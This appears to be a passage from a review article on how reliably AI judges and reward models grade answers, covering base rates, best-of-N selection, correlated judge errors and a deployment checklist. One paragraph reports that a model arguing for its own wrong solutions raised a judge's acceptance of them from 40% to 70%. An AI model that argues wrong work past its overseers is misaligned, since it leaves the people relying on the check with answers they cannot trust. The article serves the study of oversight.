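*SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, describes a Polish study of a professional exam. An AI judge received the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis, then gave three AI-written answers 85 to 90 points out of 100. The examiners had failed all three, with 8 to 37 points. Three answers are too few to estimate an error rate, but the gap is very large for a judge that had the correct analysis.

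The kind of error in the test pairs matters as much as the subject, because obvious errors inflate a judge's score. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) had GPT-5 score four answers of broadly similar quality to each of 5,000 prompts. When GPT-5 gave two answers different scores, the better answer got the higher score 67.6% of the time. Adding one deliberately bad answer per prompt raised that figure to 88.2%, although GPT-5 was no better at separating the similar answers. Planted errors can inflate a score in the same way, because judges tend to find them more easily than natural errors.

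A new generator changes both the errors and the share of answers that are correct. On JudgeBench, the choice of generator alone moved a judge's score by more than 10 points. A team that upgrades its generator may get fewer wrong answers, but the remaining ones will probably be harder to catch.

The effect of a prompt depends on the judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had judges decide whether programs solved contest problems, then removed four instructions from the prompt, including one to trace the program through an example. They measured macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers. When the judges saw only the problem and the program, removing the instructions raised Qwen3.5-35B's score from 0.661 to 0.746 but lowered gpt-oss-20B's from 0.792 to 0.723. Part of that drop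 may have come from malformed verdicts, which gpt-oss-20B produced more often without the instructions.

The same judge can look good or poor depending on what it has to decide. *PersEvalBench* (2026) contains 403 pairs in which one response makes appropriate use of what a chatbot knows about its user and the other does not. Five judges chose the better response in 89.0% of direct comparisons. When they scored each response separately from 1 to 5, the better one got the higher score in only 63.0% of pairs. Another 35.9% were ties, because the five-point scale was too coarse to show the difference. The judges scored the worse response higher in only about 1% of pairs.

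Choosing among many answers is harder than choosing between two. In *Time to REFLECT* (2026), which tests judges of AI research agents, accuracy fell when a judge had to pick the verified answer from a larger set instead of a pair. Some of that fall is inevitable, as in a four-way test, but a larger set is also more likely to contain an answer that the judge scores highly for the wrong reasons. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) had reward models choose from up to 32 programs. On one set of problems, many chose worse programs as the number of candidates grew.

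### Do test scores predict results in use?

Frick and colleagues also tested whether a reward model's score on their collection, PPE, predicts the quality of the model it helps train. PPE has pairs with checkable answers and 16,038 pairs with human votes. Nine reward models each scored 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, a copy of Llama 3.1 8B learned to prefer the top-scoring answer to a lower-ranked one. People then compared the trained models without knowing which was which, casting 12,190 votes.

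PPE scores correlated at 0.77 with the ratings of the nine trained models, and plain accuracy on pairs was the best predictor. RewardBench, the older test, correlated negatively with the same ratings. Accuracy on the human votes predicted the ratings better than accuracy on the checkable pairs did, which is unsurprising, since the ratings also came from votes.

With only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many measures, so the best of them probably looks better than it is. For the checkable pairs, their published scores and ratings give a correlation of about 0.6, which falls to about 0.3 without the top reward model, Athene-RM-70B. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that accuracy on correct and incorrect answers predicts the results of training.

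Malik and colleagues studied best-of-N selection with a much larger sample. They had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to each question in seven sets, including school mathematics, programming and factual questions. The models' RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of their choices. This is good evidence that a test of this kind can predict how well a reward model selects answers to other questions with answer keys, which most of the seven sets had. It is less helpful for choosing between two strong reward models, because including both weak and strong models makes the correlation high even if the order at the top is unreliable.

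Results for training were less encouraging. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same language model with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method. The model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before training. Reward models with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.5 could raise that average to about 60, so a higher score within that range brought little benefit. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did worse because they came from a different base model than the model being trained. The scores could be used to rule out poor reward models, but not to pick the best one for training.

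Other studies suggest that a test predicts best when it resembles the way the judge will be used. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) tests whether judges can rank several responses to one instruction. Across 15 judges, its scores correlated more closely than those of existing tests with how well the judges picked the best of eight responses. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared 30 versions of judges that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task on a phone. F1, which penalises both missed successes and false acceptances, was the best predictor of whether a judge would rank the agents correctly. Precision, the share of a judge's acceptances that are right, did not predict this at all. A judge that accepts only the most obvious successes can have high precision and still rank agents badly.

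For comparing whole models, the judging method may matter more than the choice of judge. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used judges' verdicts to predict the performance of 16 models. Replacing one strong judge with another changed the squared error by a median of 0.30, while switching from absolute scoring to pairwise comparison reduced it by a median of 0.78.

A study of this kind has to measure success in use, so it cannot directly cover questions whose answers nobody can check. For those questions, a team has to reason from the most similar questions that can be checked.

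### What the forced choice hides

Each pair in a test like JudgeBench has one correct and one incorrect answer, which is seldom true of pairs in real use. Suppose that a generator answers hard questions correctly 10% of the time and that its attempts are independent. If it answers a question twice, there is an 18% chance (2 × 0.1 × 0.9) that exactly one answer is correct, an 81% chance that neither is, and a 1% chance that both are.

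A judge that picks the correct answer in 90% of mixed pairs would then return a correct answer for only 17% of questions (0.01 + 0.18 × 0.9), close to the 19% a perfect judge would achieve. A user who knows only the judge's 90% score might expect most of the answers it picks to be right.

A judge that has to choose will name a winner even when it sees almost no difference between the answers. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compared two sets of responses whose average scores differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale. They still picked winners, and on many questions with almost equal scores, the winner changed when they repeated the comparison. Allowing ties helps only partly, because a tie does not show whether both answers are good or both are bad.

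A paired score does not show how well a judge will accept or reject answers one at a time. Suppose a judge gives the correct answer 9 points and the incorrect answer 8 on one question, and 5 and 4 on another. It ranks both pairs correctly. But no passing mark would accept both correct answers and reject both incorrect ones, because the incorrect answer with 8 points scores higher than the correct answer with 5.

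A judge with a good test score can still be wrong about most of the answers it accepts. Suppose it accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of incorrect ones. If 50 of 1,000 answers are correct, it will accept 45 of those and 95 of the 950 incorrect ones, so only 45 of its 140 acceptances will be right.

| Share of answers that are correct | Share of acceptances that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
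| 20% | 69% |
| 5% | 32% |
| 1% | 8% |

The judge behaves the same way in every row. The top row matches a balanced test, which has as many correct answers as incorrect ones. If a team uses the judge on very hard questions, its situation may be near the bottom of the table.

A direct way to test whether a judge can reject a set of wrong answers is to show it the same problem with and without a correct answer among the candidates. *When the Right Answer Is Missing* (2026) did this with the decision model Jev. Jev failed to reject sets of wrong answers when doing so required even simple arithmetic. In one experiment, it rejected wrong answers more reliably when they were far from the correct value, but only when it judged the set as a whole.

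### How often judges accept wrong answers

Elasky and colleagues measured false acceptances by judges weaker than the models they assessed. This is the situation that most worries people who cannot check the answers themselves. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Across five pairs of models and four ways of presenting the answer, false acceptances made up 7.9% to 27.7% of all verdicts. In 14 of the 20 combinations, they made up at least 70% of the judge's errors.

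Those percentages understate the problem, because most of the answers were correct and a judge can falsely accept only a wrong answer. The table gives results for judges that saw only the question and the answer. Its last two columns combine the error rates with the share of wrong answers (26% to 40%).

| Judge | Task | False acceptances, share of all verdicts | Share of wrong answers accepted | Share of acceptances that were wrong |
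|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 13.3% | 36% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 16.0% | 40% | 29% |
| gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 13.0% | 40% | 17% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 17.0% | 64% | 20% |
| Qwen3-4B | Programs | 11.3% | 32% | 18% |

Qwen3.5-35B accepted nearly two thirds of the wrong programs, but four fifths of the programs it accepted worked, because about three quarters of all the programs did. If it had the same error rates on a task where 5% of answers were correct, about 7% of the answers it accepted would be correct.

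A judge can accept more wrong answers when the model that wrote them defends them. When Claude Opus 4.6 argued for its own solutions, Opus 4.5, acting as the judge, accepted 70% of the wrong ones, up from 40% without the defence. It also rejected far fewer correct ones, so the defence made it more likely to accept solutions in general, whether right or wrong.

An independent critic helped some judges but not others. One critique reduced Qwen3.5-35B's false acceptances from 17.0% to 7.9% of all verdicts, but gpt-oss-20B's rose from 13.0% to 14.9%. Elasky and colleagues found that debate between an author and a critic helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. This explanation is plausible but not established, because it rests on only five pairs of models. A team can check both conditions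 on questions that have an answer key before adding a critic.

### Choosing the best of several answers

Landesberg's main experiment shows how a judge with a reasonable-looking test score can still choose answers poorly. GPT-5 scored answers from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared each score with a stored reference score. The correlation across all answers was 0.47. But best-of-N selection depends on telling apart answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the correlation was only 0.27.

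The overall figure was higher because some prompts generally had better answers than others, and both sets of scores reflected this. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variation in the reference scores.

To measure the practical benefit, Landesberg compared GPT-5's choices with random choice and with always picking the answer that had the highest reference score:

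share of the possible gain = (judge's choice − random choice) / (best choice − random choice)

Each term is the average reference score of the chosen answers. GPT-5 achieved 21.0% of the possible gain and picked the best of the four answers for 31.6% of prompts. Random choice would pick the best answer about a quarter of the time.

Ties were a large part of the problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and two answers to the same prompt got equal scores about two thirds of the time. Suppose four answers have true scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives them all the same score, the team has to choose at random and gets an average true score of 0.74.

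Having GPT-5 compare two answers directly, instead of scoring each separately, recovered much of the lost information. On 7,000 pairs, direct comparison reduced the share of ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and increased the share of the possible gain captured from 21.1% to 61.2%. About 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which raised the figures somewhat. On the pairs that separate scores had left tied, direct comparison was right 66.3% of the time when the difference in quality was small and 94.1% when it was large.

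But direct comparison did not help in a smaller trial with four answers per prompt. GPT-4.1 mini captured 26.2% of the gain by scoring each answer separately and 12.3% by comparing every pair. GPT-5 captured 79.8% with separate scores and 68.6% with comparisons. The trial had only 100 prompts for GPT-4.1 mini and 40 for GPT-5. With separate scores, GPT-5 also captured nearly four times as much of the gain as it had on the main experiment's 5,000 prompts, so the trial must have differed from that experiment in some important way, perhaps in its reference scores.

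The 21% is also a poor guide to how other judges perform. On a shared set of 500 prompts, GPT-5.2 captured 69.4% of the gain and Llama 3.3 70B captured 18.6%. Landesberg suggests that selection becomes worthwhile when the correlation within prompts reaches about 0.4, but the thresholds are rough. According to the same table, a correlation of 0.17 should be enough to capture 25% of the gain. Yet GPT-5 captured less than that with a correlation of 0.27, so it is safer to measure the gain directly.

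### Why agreement among judges cannot replace the missing key

When there is no answer key, one option is to take a majority vote among several judges. Judges often make the same mistakes, so the vote can be less accurate than it would be if their mistakes were independent. With independent mistakes, nine judges who were each right 70% of the time would reach the right majority answer 90% of the time.

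Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this with six leading models on 400 pairs from RewardBench 2. Three came from Google and the others were GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.44. To express this as a number of independent judges, the researchers used a standard formula for n judges with an average error correlation of ρ:

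effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For six judges this gives 6 / (1 + 5 × 0.44), or about 1.9. The figure describes how much the judges' average error rate would vary by chance, so it does not mean two judges could replace the six. Using different companies' models did not help, because errors were about as strongly correlated across companies as among Google's own models.

Wrong labels could account for much of that correlation. Suppose 4% of the labels are wrong, and each judge is truly right on 96% of pairs and makes mistakes independently of the others. Each judge would appear to be right 92% of the time. But nearly all the judges would disagree with the wrong labels, so their recorded errors would have a correlation of about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that random label errors barely affect the correlation for weaker judges, but strong judges make so few errors of their own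 that a few wrong labels affect it far more. The true effective number may well be higher than 1.9.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion without relying on that test. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 human annotators. The nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they matched the human majority 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right almost every time. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two similar sets of items, the best judge was more accurate than the majority vote. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent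 judges. Some items are ambiguous, so judges that jointly disagree with the annotators are not always wrong.

AI judges also tend to make the same mistakes when grading against checklists. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), when Jev made a mistake on HealthBench, a set of health questions, three language-model judges gave the same wrong verdict 55.8% of the time. The rate would have been 27.5% if the errors were independent.

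Shared errors can also make a comparison between two systems look more certain than it is. Ten judges voting on 100 pairs cast 1,000 votes, but the sample is still only 100 pairs. When Hossain and colleagues treated the votes as independent, the result was significant in 79% of their resampled sets. Counting each pair once reduced this to 52%.

Disagreement between judges is more informative than agreement. If two judges choose different answers in 20% of pairs that each have one correct answer, at least one is wrong each time, so their average error rate across all pairs must be at least 10%. When they agree, both may be right or both may have learned the same misconception, and only evidence from outside the judges can show which. Hossain and colleagues recommend labelling a small trusted set to estimate how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. On open questions, those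 labels must come from experts, planted defects or later outcomes.

### Deciding whether to use a judge

Before using a judge, a team should collect the following evidence.

1. Define the decision and the cost of each kind of error. Then have experts grade a random sample of real answers to estimate how many are correct. If they find 10 correct answers in 200, the true share could be anywhere from about 2.4% to 9%. For a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of incorrect ones, the share of acceptances that are right could then be anywhere from 18% to 47%.

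2. Build pairs from the most similar questions that have an answer key, using the actual generator and judge prompt. Report results separately for questions the judge cannot solve.

3. Test the judge in the way the team will use it. For best-of-N selection, give it N answers and measure the share of the possible gain that it captures. For acceptance, include questions with no correct answer and count the wrong answers it accepts.

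4. On the open questions themselves, test whether the judge notices planted defects and ignores harmless changes.

5. Run the judge on real work for a time without acting on its verdicts. Have experts who cannot see the verdicts review a sample of the answers it accepted and a sample of those it rejected.

The rarer correct answers are, the more testing a judge needs. Suppose that 5% of answers are correct, the judge accepts 90% of those correct answers, and the team wants 90% of all accepted answers to be correct. The judge may then accept only about 0.5% of wrong answers. To show this with reasonable confidence, the team would need to test the judge on about 570 wrong answers, and the judge would have to reject all of them.

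After a change, the team should repeat the measurements that the change could affect.

| Change | What to measure again |
|---|---|
| New generator | The share of correct answers, accuracy on pairs from the new generator, and false acceptances of its wrong answers |
| New judge, or a new version of the same judge | Everything, including whether it shares the generator's mistakes |
| New judge prompt or scoring scale | Invalid verdicts, ties, accuracy and the passing mark |
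| New kind of question | The expert sample, the planted defects and the questions the judge cannot solve |
| More answers to choose from | The share of the possible gain at the new number, and the quality of the top-scoring answers |
| Use in training | Experts' grades for the trained model's answers, at intervals during training |

A team should not let a judge approve answers if too many of its approvals would be wrong, given the share of answers expected to be correct. The team also should not use a judge for this if it lacks the facts a question depends on, or if it accepts damaged answers as readily as sound ones. If qualified experts cannot agree on which answers are acceptable, the team cannot check whether the judge's approvals are right and should not act on them alone.

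A judge should meet the strictest standard when it is used for training. A model in training learns whatever the judge rewards, so an error that is rare at first can become common. A team that cannot run repeated expert checks during training should not use the judge's verdicts as rewards on open questions.

A judge that is not good enough to approve answers may still help find specific faults that a person can confirm. The team should also have someone read a random sample of the answers the judge did not flag, because a reviewer who sees only flagged answers won't see the faulty ones it missed.
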